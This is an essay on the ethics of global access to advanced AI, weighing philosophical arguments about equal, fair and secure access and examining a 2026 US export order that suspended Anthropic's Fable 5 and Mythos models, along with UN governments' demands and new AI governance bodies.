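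In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) examine such gaps for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They distinguish the availability of agents, their quality, and how many someone can run at once. Availability has two parts. An agent is structurally available to a person if the law permits it, a company offers it where she lives, and the needed infrastructure exists. It is accessible if she can also afford it, understand it and use it in her language. Even people with the same agents may get different results, because some know more about the work or supervise the agents better.

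Sharp and colleagues mainly discuss people and organisations, but they think similar dynamics apply between states. For instance, a government could let companies export only agents that plan less well or act less independently than the versions sold at home. Agents would then be available in other countries, but their quality would be lower.

They suggest universal structural availability "as a threshold condition", especially where people need agents to obtain services or opportunities. Taken alone, this threshold is low. A Ugandan who can legally subscribe to an agent and has the connection to run it meets the condition even if the subscription costs more than she earns. They also discuss a stronger idea, universal basic agency, which would entitle all citizens to agents good enough to be useful, while allowing some people to have better agents or more of them. They treat it as a possible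 policy for research rather than a finished proposal, and leave open what a fully fair distribution would be. They also warn that a single government provider could weaken competition, and that forced redistribution of compute could take resources from large projects with substantial benefits.

A threshold works well for tasks such as filling in a benefits form, where one person's better agent does not make another's less useful. It works less well when agents compete. Sharp and colleagues expect agents to negotiate and bid for their users, and the user with the weaker agent may get a worse deal. Suppose a cotton farmer in Mali has one competent agent, and the trading company buying her crop has a thousand excellent ones. Her agent might have been enough the year before, when the company had none. Limiting the company's agents could raise the price she receives, so it would not be levelling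 down in Parfit's sense.

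## The argument that access is owed equally

The Malian cotton farmer would do better with agents as good as the trading company's, but that alone doesn't oblige anyone to supply them. Erman and Furendal (2022) argue in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that fairness in governing AI covers how its benefits and burdens are distributed, as well as how AI systems treat individuals, but they don't say which distribution would be fair.

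Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what rich countries owe poor ones, and three of their arguments could support the farmer's claim. One is based on the luck of where people are born, another on fairness in trade, and the third on the duty to justify restrictions on other people. A fourth argument is based on the work that people in many countries have put into AI.

### The luck of birthplace

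1. Nobody deserves to have been born in one country rather than another.
2. Facts that people don't deserve should not determine their life chances.
3. Advanced AI affects people's life chances, and their access to it depends heavily on where they were born.
4. Access to advanced AI should therefore not depend on birthplace.

This argument grew out of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their class or talents. He thought they would accept inequalities only if they benefited the worst off, a rule he called the difference principle. But he applied it only within a single state.

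Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge replied that the people choosing the rules shouldn't know their nationality either. Pogge called nationality "one further deep contingency", like race or social class, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Beitz argued that trade had joined countries in one scheme of cooperation, so people's obligations no longer ended at national borders.

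Even this argument doesn't lead to equal shares. Suppose that under one rule everyone in the world gains 10 from AI, while under another the poorest gain 12 and Americans gain 40. A global difference principle favours the second rule. An American lead in AI could therefore be just, but only if no workable alternative would leave the poorest better off. Today's distribution probably fails that test, since companies could sell cheaper subscriptions in Malawi without making anyone else much worse off.

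Thomas Nagel rejects extending this argument to the whole world. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), he argues that fellow citizens owe one another equality because their state forces laws on them and does so in their name. No government does this to all of humanity. Nagel accepts that people must help foreigners who face starvation or violence, but he regards this as a humanitarian duty rather than a matter of justice. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) summarises his view as being that human rights apply to everyone, while economic and social rights apply only within states. The philosopher Brian Barry also doubted that trade was enough to create duties of fair play. He noted that Europe's prehistoric Beaker Folk traded with their neighbours, but nobody would say that they formed a single cooperative enterprise.

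Rawls took a position between Nagel's and Beitz's. He held that the duty to help other societies ends once they can sustain decent institutions. He doubted that money would be the main form of help, and the encyclopedia suggests that technical knowledge and institutional advice might serve better. Helping a struggling state use AI in its courts or tax office would fit this duty well, but a poor country with a decent government could claim nothing under it. Rawls did object to inequalities that damage relations between peoples, so he might have worried about a lead in AI so large that other countries could no longer negotiate treaties as equals.

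Simon Caney, another philosopher, replies that duties of justice don't depend on a shared state or economy. He imagines two societies that know of each other but have never interacted, one rich and one very poor. A person in the rich society has the same abilities and needs as a person in the poor one, and they work equally hard. Caney can't see what would entitle one of them to more than the other.

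Critics respond by imagining that Atlantis rises from the sea into a perfectly just world, and that each of its inhabitants owns a few diamonds. If Caney is right, the world has become unjust merely because richer strangers have appeared. That is hard to believe, but the example has little bearing on AI, because Americans and Malawians already trade under common rules and American law determines which chips Malawians may buy.

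Philosophers disagree about whether such ties justify a global difference principle. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel think that international institutions create a duty to take everyone's interests into account, which is weaker than the equality that citizens owe one another. If Nagel is right, people everywhere still have a claim to a minimum, but a very low one. It might include AI that warns of famine, but it would not include a coding assistant.

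### Fair gains from trade

In *Fairness in Practice* (James, 2012), the philosopher Aaron James starts from the practice of international trade instead of from human equality in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Countries rely on a common market in order to raise their national incomes.
2. They create the gains from trade together, as equals, and all have a similar interest in larger gains.
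3. No country has a prior claim to a larger share.
4. Countries should therefore share the gains equally, unless poor countries receive more.

James adds that trade must leave nobody worse off than if their country had not traded at all, and that each country must divide its share equally among its citizens.

Suppose two countries have equal populations. Without trade, the rich one earns 100 and the poor one 10. With trade, they earn 110 and 12. Trade has added 12 in total, so dividing the gains equally would leave them with 106 and 16. The rich country would still earn more than six times as much. Simon Cotton, reviewing James's *Fairness in Practice* in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2014), counts this as a strength, because James can criticise the World Trade Organization, which sets the rules for most international trade, without expecting it to act as a charity that corrects every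 inequality.

James also lets a country keep extra gains that come from its population, natural resources or level of development. *Egalitarian Trade Justice* argues that his own premises commit him to more equality. In one of its examples, two rich and two poor countries have each gained 3 from trade. According to the paper, James would let the poor countries keep more if they had gained it through the market, but he would not transfer anything to them afterwards. The paper finds no good reason for that distinction and would give the poor countries 4 each and the rich ones 2.

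The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* applies James's argument to AI. The title refers to restrictions that a dominant country places on trade in AI chips, models and cloud services. The essay argues that even when Washington aims such restrictions at China, they can further disadvantage developing countries that already start behind in the digital economy. It draws on James's reply to defenders of the WTO's strict patent rules, who say the rules make competition fair because companies can't use ideas that their rivals paid to develop. James answers that competition is fair only if each country gets its fair share of the gains, and that poor countries may need to use patented ideas freely to get theirs.

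One objection is that James's rule divides the gains from trade, but a sale that never happens produces no gains. If an American company declines to sell chips to Ghana, it hasn't taken an unfair share of anything.

A defender of James can reply that his principles govern the whole trading system over time, not individual sales. Ghana opens its market to American goods and protects American patents under WTO rules, so it can reasonably ask what it gets in return. It also can't easily leave. Cotton points out that the WTO is so large, and so strict about applying one set of rules to all members, that countries have no attractive alternative to joining.

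This reply gives Ghana a claim to fair terms of trade, but not specifically to AI. The United States could meet the claim with cheaper models or help building data centres, but also by cutting tariffs on Ghanaian chocolate.

James's starting point is also open to dispute. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Fairness in Practice* argues that he derives his principles from the best interpretation of trade as it exists, without clear standards for judging which interpretation is best. An official who thinks trade exists partly to strengthen allies would not accept that its only shared purpose is to raise national incomes.

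### Restrictions that need justifying

Laura Valentini's argument starts from the premise that whoever restricts other people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to them. Governments restrict the freedom of people in other countries, so they owe those people a justification too. The argument doesn't require anyone to agree on the purpose of trade.

The argument for equal access depends heavily on what counts as a restriction. Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, holds that one agent coerces another, even without threats, if it "foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints" on the other's freedom, compared with what that freedom would have been without the intervention. Cutting someone off from food or education counts, but eating the last biscuit in the office is too trivial. A chief executive who dismisses half the staff coerces them and owes them an explanation,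 but a good reason, such as saving the company from bankruptcy, can justify the dismissals. Valentini also describes systemic coercion, in which a set of rules, such as those of international trade and finance, restricts people because enough others support it.

Export controls fit this definition. If Nvidia and an Indonesian company agree on a sale and the US government blocks it, the Indonesian company has fewer options than it would have had otherwise. Nagel might deny that Washington owes the company a justification. He says that a state merely enforces its border controls against foreigners and doesn't ask foreigners to accept them. Valentini finds this implausible. A highwayman doesn't ask his victims to endorse the robbery either, but he still needs to justify it.

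The Cairo Review applies Valentini's argument to companies as well as governments, because companies set the terms for using their models and cloud services. The argument fits companies less well, because a woman in Malawi whom Anthropic refuses to serve has much the same options as if Anthropic had never existed. The essay's economic argument might strengthen the case. It is that AI tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that a single provider can serve the whole market most cheaply, because a model costs a great deal to develop but little to supply to one more user. If everyone came to depend on one company, the property rules that protected its position could be a form of systemic coercion. That is plausible for the most capable models, but less so where people can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good.

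Valentini (2014), in *Two Pictures of the Global-justice Debate*, doesn't conclude that everyone should have equal shares. She describes her view as requiring more than assistance to poor states but less than applying domestic principles of equality worldwide. She mainly identifies practices that a just world economy must exclude, and calls for fairer WTO rules and measures against harmful tax competition. When the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan asked why countries shouldn't share the gains from trade equally by default, she answered that she had left the question open. Tan (2014), in *Sufficiency, Equality and the Consequences of Global Coercion*, also discusses Nicole Hassoun, who agrees that the global order is coercive but infers only duties of humanitarian aid.

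For AI, Valentini's argument most clearly supports a right to a justification. A government that blocks a sale must have reasons that the people affected could accept, and it must change the rule if it has none. A sound security reason would meet this requirement, even though the Indonesian company would still not get its chips.

*Silicon Borders* adds an argument from economic interdependence, which it attributes to Beitz. It suggests that AI infrastructure is becoming as important to national economies as energy or water, and that countries that depend on one another should share such essential resources fairly. Philosophers such as Hillel Steiner and Mathias Risse think everyone has a claim to natural resources like oil and copper because nobody made them, but that reason does not extend to AI models and data centres, which people made. The essay's other analogy, to physical trade routes,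 is better. The owner of a canal may charge tolls to recover the cost of digging it, but has much less right to turn ships away at will. By this analogy, countries could demand AI services on reasonable terms, but not part-ownership of the infrastructure.

### What other countries contributed

Some people in poorer countries have a more direct claim, because they helped to make the technology:

1. People who help to make something valuable deserve a fair return.
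2. People in many countries helped to make advanced AI. They wrote text that developers used for training, labelled data, or mined minerals for the hardware.
3. Many of them have not received a fair return.
4. They therefore deserve more than they have received.

Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, reports that data-labelling platforms recruit large numbers of people in developing countries and pay them much less than they pay Europeans. If these workers want the advanced versions of the tools they helped improve, they pay the same price as customers in rich countries.

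The usual objection is that the workers have already been paid, and a bricklayer who accepts a wage isn't also owed a room in the house. This objection is strong if the wage was fair and the worker had reasonable alternatives, but many workers in poor countries lack such alternatives. It doesn't apply to writers whose work developers used without asking or paying them.

Payments for minerals may have gone to the wrong people. Pogge criticises the "resource privilege", his term for international rules that let any group controlling a country sell its resources, however badly it treats the population. Leif Wenar goes further and argues that a country's resources belong to its citizens, so rulers who sell them without the people's consent are thieves. If he is right, paying a dictator for cobalt doesn't settle what the buyer owes the country's citizens.

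This is a claim about what people deserve, so it supports a merit rule. Valentini mentions division by contribution as a pattern that aims neither at equality nor at giving everyone enough. Under such a rule, a country that contributed nothing would receive nothing, while the United States would receive a large share because it supplied much of the money, engineering and text behind today's models. A Kenyan labeller could demand back pay and a writer could demand a licence fee, but neither could demand as much access as an American on these grounds.

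### Objections to equal claims

Only the argument from birthplace comes close to supporting equal access, so objections to equality threaten it most.

One objection to equal access is that developers spent their own money on their models, so nobody else seems entitled to a share. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no government can keep property distributed in a chosen pattern, such as equality, without violating people's property rights. Followers of Rawls reply that property rights themselves depend on what justice requires. A society has to decide which property rules are fair, and it already limits many property rights, for example by letting patents expire.

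People who side with Nozick won't accept that reply, but their own view includes a right to sell. That view doesn't justify a government stopping a willing company from serving foreign customers, though the company itself may turn them away. Equal access also doesn't require anyone to seize a model. Governments could buy subscriptions for people who can't afford them, as they buy vaccines from private manufacturers. Nozick would still object to the taxes that fund this, just as he would object to taxes for schools.

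Many people think that a government should put its own citizens first. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that patriotism requires a special devotion to one's own nation that is incompatible with impartial morality. David Miller and other liberal nationalists claim more modestly that nationality has some moral weight, so the principles that apply among citizens may not apply between countries.

The best reply is that partiality is acceptable in some situations but not in others. A mother may spend her wages on her own children, but if she marks exams for a living, she mustn't give them extra points. Similarly, the US government may use American taxes to buy computing time for American universities. Devotion to Americans is harder to accept as a reason for stopping a private sale to Ghana merely to keep Ghanaians behind. Because this reply leaves rich countries free to give their citizens better AI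 than foreigners have, it supports a minimum level of access and fair terms of trade more easily than it supports equal access.

Equal access could spread the ability to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. In *Minding the AI Power Gap* (2023), Gruver-Barr and LaForge dismissed attempts to contain AI, partly on the ground that AI is software and not a weapon of mass destruction. But software can also do serious harm, such as shutting down a hospital. The Cairo Review warns that governments can use security as a cover for protectionism, and adds that claims of justice may be too strict to weigh against security. That last point is weak, because the people whom an attack would kill have strict claims too.

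A better reply is that nobody is owed the means to harm others, so equality requires equal safeguards rather than unlimited access. A model too dangerous for the public in Nigeria is also too dangerous for the public in Nevada. *Silicon Borders* accepts restrictions on truly strategic technologies, provided someone checks whether they work and whether security is the real motive. This reply works for online use, where a supplier can apply the same safeguards everywhere. It is much less convincing for model weights, because some countries guard them better than others.

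If developers must share what they make, they may invest less in new models, and poor people may wait longer for the medicines that those models help to discover. According to the Cairo Review, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost over $100 million to develop, and later models could cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Under the difference principle, high profits are just if they really are necessary for progress that benefits the worst off. But developers would have to show that they need all of those profits, and wider access may cost them very little. A Ugandan who can't afford $20 a month for a chatbot currently brings its developer no revenue. If answering her questions costs $1 a month, a $2 subscription would add to the company's profits, as long as richer customers couldn't buy it too. When chips are scarce, the subscription could instead reduce profits, because her questions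 may displace those of someone who would pay $20. The argument for cheaper subscriptions also doesn't extend to sharing the chips themselves.

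## Access that the supplier can withdraw

A $2 subscription helps a Ugandan only while someone is willing to sell it to her. If her clinic comes to rely on it, a decision in Washington or San Francisco could leave the clinic without it overnight. This could happen whether Uganda got access because it was capable, because the supplier trusted it or because everyone had an equal claim.

Access is secure if the supplier cannot withdraw it at will, meaning without having to give a reason that anyone else can test. The supplier includes the government with legal power over the company, since an American developer has to obey a US government order even if doing so breaks its contracts. Secure access can still be revocable, just as a tenant with a lease has a secure home although her landlord can evict her for not paying the rent. Nobody can revoke a country's access to a model whose weights it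 has downloaded, but access to a model online is usually both revocable and insecure.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to care about security even if the supply never stops. Isaiah Berlin and many other liberals thought that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues instead that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily, an idea he calls non-domination and traces to ancient Rome.

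Pettit's standard example of domination without interference is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The slave still has to keep his master in a good mood. Pettit calls power arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to consider the interests of the people it affects. A tax office interferes with people but doesn't dominate them, provided they control it through laws, courts and elections.

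Suppose a supplier sells Kenya as much AI as it wants at a low price, and Kenyan hospitals and ministries organise their work around it. The Kenyan government now has a reason to drop a planned tax on foreign technology companies, even if nobody has asked it to. A generous supply can make this worse, because a country that uses more AI has more to lose if the supplier withdraws it. Under Valentini's argument, a government must justify the restrictions it imposes on foreigners. Under Pettit's, an unchecked power to restrict them is also objectionable, even if the government has never used it.

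Pettit's "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010) applies the idea to states, but mainly to those that represent their people. Secure access for a dictatorship might benefit the dictator more than anyone else.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference more likely. On their view, a country should treat a cut-off like any other risk. Suppose a foreign model is worth 100 a year to a country, a domestic one is worth 70, and each year there is a 5 percent chance of a cut-off costing 300. The foreign model is still worth 85 a year on average, so the country should use it. A follower of Pettit could answer that the chance may be only 5 percent because the government takes care not to offend the supplier, and that the calculation leaves out what the country gives up by doing so.

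### The order of 12 June

Bergen and Nussbaum write in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that Europeans discussed losing American technology as a theoretical danger until June 2026. The case that changed this began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June the company released Fable 5, the version with guardrails, to the public. Agencies within the US Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved the launch, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

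Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive discussed the matter with US officials. An official says in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to limit Fable to American citizens, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

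Mayer Brown identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular products and doesn't bind that company's competitors. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the letter.

Lutnick's stated reason for the controls was the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a document obtained by Reuters (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). The official who spoke to Axios said the technology had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

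Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the government had enough reason to act. The company said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described only a narrow failure of the safeguards. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no developer could release anything new. Helen Toner of CSET, a former member of OpenAI's board, agreed that nobody can fully prevent such failures and expected OpenAI's and Google's models to have them too. The order did not apply to OpenAI, although its models had shown comparable abilities.

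Some people suspected the order had another motive. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* treats the order as part of that dispute. The administration said the two matters were unrelated, but the defence secretary publicly connected them. On Pettit's account, the power was arbitrary even if officials acted in good faith, because the customers who lost access had no way to check.

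The ban ended in stages. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

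Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures. If the government adopted such a scale, customers could at least know in advance what kind of failure might make them lose access to a model.

### Britain and the European Union

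DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. An unnamed source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had helped Anthropic check Fable's safeguards before its launch.

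Even if American officials had defended the refusal on the grounds that a Russian agent can open an account in London, the sensible remedy would have been better checks on who is using the model. A British hospital could pass those checks as easily as an American one.

The Next Web writes that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had their tools disabled without warning. Fable had been public for only a few days, so few of them can have depended on it heavily. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* also stresses that customers lost two models, not Anthropic's whole service. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would do far more damage.

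Reports conflict about what the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the order cut the agency off, while some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version of Mythos. But an ENISA official had said in early June that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides were then still negotiating how Europe would keep the model safe. The agency may therefore have lost an offer of access rather than a tool it was using.

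The EU had to talk to the White House as well as Anthropic to get the offer back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that on 1 July, the day after the controls ended, a European Commission spokesman said the EU still hoped to obtain Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

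The order also barred people who defend computer systems in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Toner thought export controls were poorly suited to the purpose because allies were supposed to be using the models at that moment to protect themselves. Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Canada's government had received access to Mythos only that month.

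The order sorted people by nationality, which put an Estonian security engineer in the same group as a Chinese intelligence officer. No rule based on trust would do that, and restoring Americans' access first was inconsistent with a rule based on equality.

France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would use a tool from the French developer Mistral, because France could not rely on the "goodwill" of partners able to cut it off. His objection is close to Pettit's complaint. At that week's G7 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called instead for broad and inclusive access to American models. Washington could grant that access without meeting Lecornu's objection if it could still withdraw it at any time. *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (Rose, Rinke and Payne) reports that, according to diplomats, the leaders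 also discussed giving access to selected "trusted partners". Such a list would help the countries on it, but their access would be secure only if Washington needed a good reason to remove them.

### GPT-5.6 and the review framework

Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. A developer can give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models.

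On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but held back at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress.

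The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank often critical of Trump, argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns. If the think tank is right, the episode illustrates the concern behind non-domination well, because most of OpenAI's customers, both in the United States and abroad, had to wait even though nobody had ordered the company to do anything.

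The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. The framework doesn't cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

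Losing access matters most for cybersecurity. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software, a government that gets the model 30 days early has a month to fix them. If developers may share models only with the US government, allied governments and their testing institutes lose that month. Britain's institute already depends on developers' cooperation. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, and Britain had no right to the model.

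### Why revocable access can mean wider access

A supplier has good reason to keep the power to withdraw a model. Developers often learn what a model can do only after millions of people have tried it, and a supplier that discovers a serious danger must be able to act before someone exploits it. Without that power, a cautious supplier would refuse many of the customers it now serves.

In the earlier example of a trust rule, access would bring a country benefits worth 10 and an expected harm of 20, so a supplier that could never withdraw it should refuse. Now suppose that the supplier can revoke access, and that it would stop the harm in time with probability d. It should grant access if

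p × H × (1 − d) < B

where p × H is the expected harm and B is the benefit, as before. In the example, d has to be more than one half. If the supplier would catch three-quarters of the dangers in time, the expected harm falls to 5 and the country gets its model. A government that insists on irrevocable access may end up with none.

The argument supports revocable use but not sharing model weights. It also depends on monitoring, because a supplier can't stop an attack it doesn't notice. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could detect and study attempts to get past the safeguards. Foreign hospitals and ministries would therefore have to give up some privacy to get wider access.

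Most misuse doesn't call for cutting off a whole country. If the supplier can identify an attacker, it can close the attacker's account and leave the others open. A general shutdown makes sense only when the model itself is dangerous or when the supplier can't tell attackers from other users.

False alarms are the main drawback of revocable access. If the supplier cuts a country off needlessly with probability r, and the country loses L when that happens, its expected gain falls from B to B − rL. L would be large for a hospital that had reorganised its wards around a model, so a hospital may decide not to use the model for anything important. The country then misses some of the benefit the supplier meant to provide. Allowing the supplier to withdraw access only in response to real dangers would keep d high and make r small.

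Several of the order's critics accept that the government should have the power to block models but object to how it used that power. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Transformer takes a similar view, and the Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

### Withdrawal for cause

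A government could keep an emergency power and still give the reasons that a fair trust rule requires. It might suspend a model immediately, then send its reasons within a few days to the developer and the affected foreign governments. It could keep technical details secret, but it would have to name the ability it feared and apply the same standard to every model with that ability. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to explain in June why it left out GPT-5.5.

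When the danger is less urgent, advance notice is more useful than an explanation afterwards, because a ministry with 30 days' warning can move its work to another model. Even in an emergency, the supplier could offer an older model instead, as Anthropic in effect did by keeping its other models running.

A suspension should also expire automatically, perhaps after two weeks, unless officials renew it based on new evidence. The June controls lasted less than three weeks, but nothing required the department to lift them. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

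That would mainly protect Americans. Kenya has no vote in Congress, so an appeal would help it only if foreign customers could bring one. A June lawsuit may test how American courts treat losses abroad. According to HSF Kramer, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government because its Canadian teams lost access to Anthropic's models.

Pettit describes two ways of protecting people from domination. These safeguards are a form of what he calls constitutional provision, in which rules and courts limit the stronger party. But no court can force the United States to keep such a promise when it invokes national security. The other way, reciprocal power, is to give the weaker party the means to defend itself, such as the ability to leave or retaliate.

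A second supplier offers much protection against being cut off only if it answers to a different government. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 percent chance of cutting a country off in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25 percent. If one official can stop both with the same letter, the chance is close to 5 percent. The EU's temporary substitute for Mythos came from another American company, so it offered little protection. A model from Mistral, or an open-weight model on European machines, would offer more, although a weaker model can replace only part of what a hospital or security agency has lost. Keeping two systems ready also costs money every year.

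Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a form of retaliation in which Canada, Britain and other European countries, South Korea and Japan would pool computing resources and use their companies' places in the technology supply chain as leverage. This could work for the Netherlands, which makes machines that American chip companies need. Malawi has no such companies and little money for a backup supplier, so its access would depend on promises it can't enforce or on models it can download and keep.

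## What countries ask for, and what open models and new institutions give them

Governments that can't build frontier models or force others to provide them can still say what they want. At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations raised it.

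Governments make four demands. Some want affordable access to good models, while others want the capacity to build or adapt models themselves. Some want a voice in the rules for AI, and some want to be free of rules that others write. A country can get one of these without the rest; for example, a government could attend every negotiation on AI but own no chips.

### What governments said in September

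*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the main statements from governments outside China and the Western AI powers.

South Korea made the clearest case for access. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country or person would miss out on AI's "fundamental benefits". His goal resembles Frankfurt's view that everyone should have enough. A supplier could meet it with cheap services while keeping its chips and know-how to itself.

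Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, worried about losing access. He told the Security Council that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Whether pacing restricts access depends on who has to slow down. If every developer stopped at today's level, countries that are behind would have time to catch up. But rules that let licensed developers continue and barred newcomers from training large models would protect the companies already in front. When Dar spoke, Finland and Norway had just launched an appeal, which 22 leaders supported, for independent testing of frontier models before release. Costly safety tests could have a similar effect, since Anthropic can pay for them more easily than a start-up in Karachi.

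Bangladesh and India both want AI capacity, but they ask different things of other countries. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable technology, all of which others would have to provide. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, claimed a right for each nation to develop its own models. Other countries could respect that right by not interfering, but India needs foreign chips to exercise it.

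Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that AI needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Such equality between states would give Barbados, with under 300,000 people, the same standing as India. South Africa also asked for an African role in making the rules and linked it to the continent's critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI infrastructure to minerals too, including cobalt. Those two governments have minerals they could withhold, while Barbados has to rely mainly on the rules.

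Nigeria and Argentina objected to restrictions. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," and listed healthcare, education and farming among the benefits at stake. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed any advance regulation of AI and promised tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. Such promises may attract investors, but they can't make a foreign model available, because an American export rule binds the seller however lightly Argentina regulates the buyer.

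Some of these demands conflict. A treaty that every state helped write would satisfy Barbados, but Argentina would object to being bound by it. Cheap foreign AI would please a government that wants access, but might take customers from the local developers that India wants to encourage.

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, explain such differences mainly by what each country can do. In their account, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates seek control over their own technology and rules, most African Union members put development first, Southeast Asian countries try to balance competing sets of rules, and small island states work through international bodies. Cai and Guan therefore doubt that developing countries will soon form a single bloc, and expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as the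 price of compute or the lack of data in local languages.

### What the institutions can deliver

Governments have created or proposed several bodies and agreements that could meet some of these demands. Their stated aims are broad, but they have committed very little money or compute.

| Body or agreement | Who takes part | What it offers | Money or compute committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All governments, with companies, academics and civil society | Discussion | None in its stated mandate |
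| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | An annual report and shorter briefs | None in its stated mandate |
| Proposed UN fund | Undecided | Help with building capacity | None by late September 2026 |
| India summit declaration | 91 signatories | Shared aims and a voluntary platform | No binding commitment |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Cooperation and joint research | None in its founding announcement |

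The General Assembly set up the Dialogue and the panel in August 2025. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share what has worked, on topics that include open models and gaps in computing capacity. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet next in New York in May 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence supplies evidence for those talks. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a shortage of compute but can't tell anyone to end it. According to the United Nations, all member states receive the panel's assessments at the same time. This is a small form of equality, and it matters most to ministries without their own experts.

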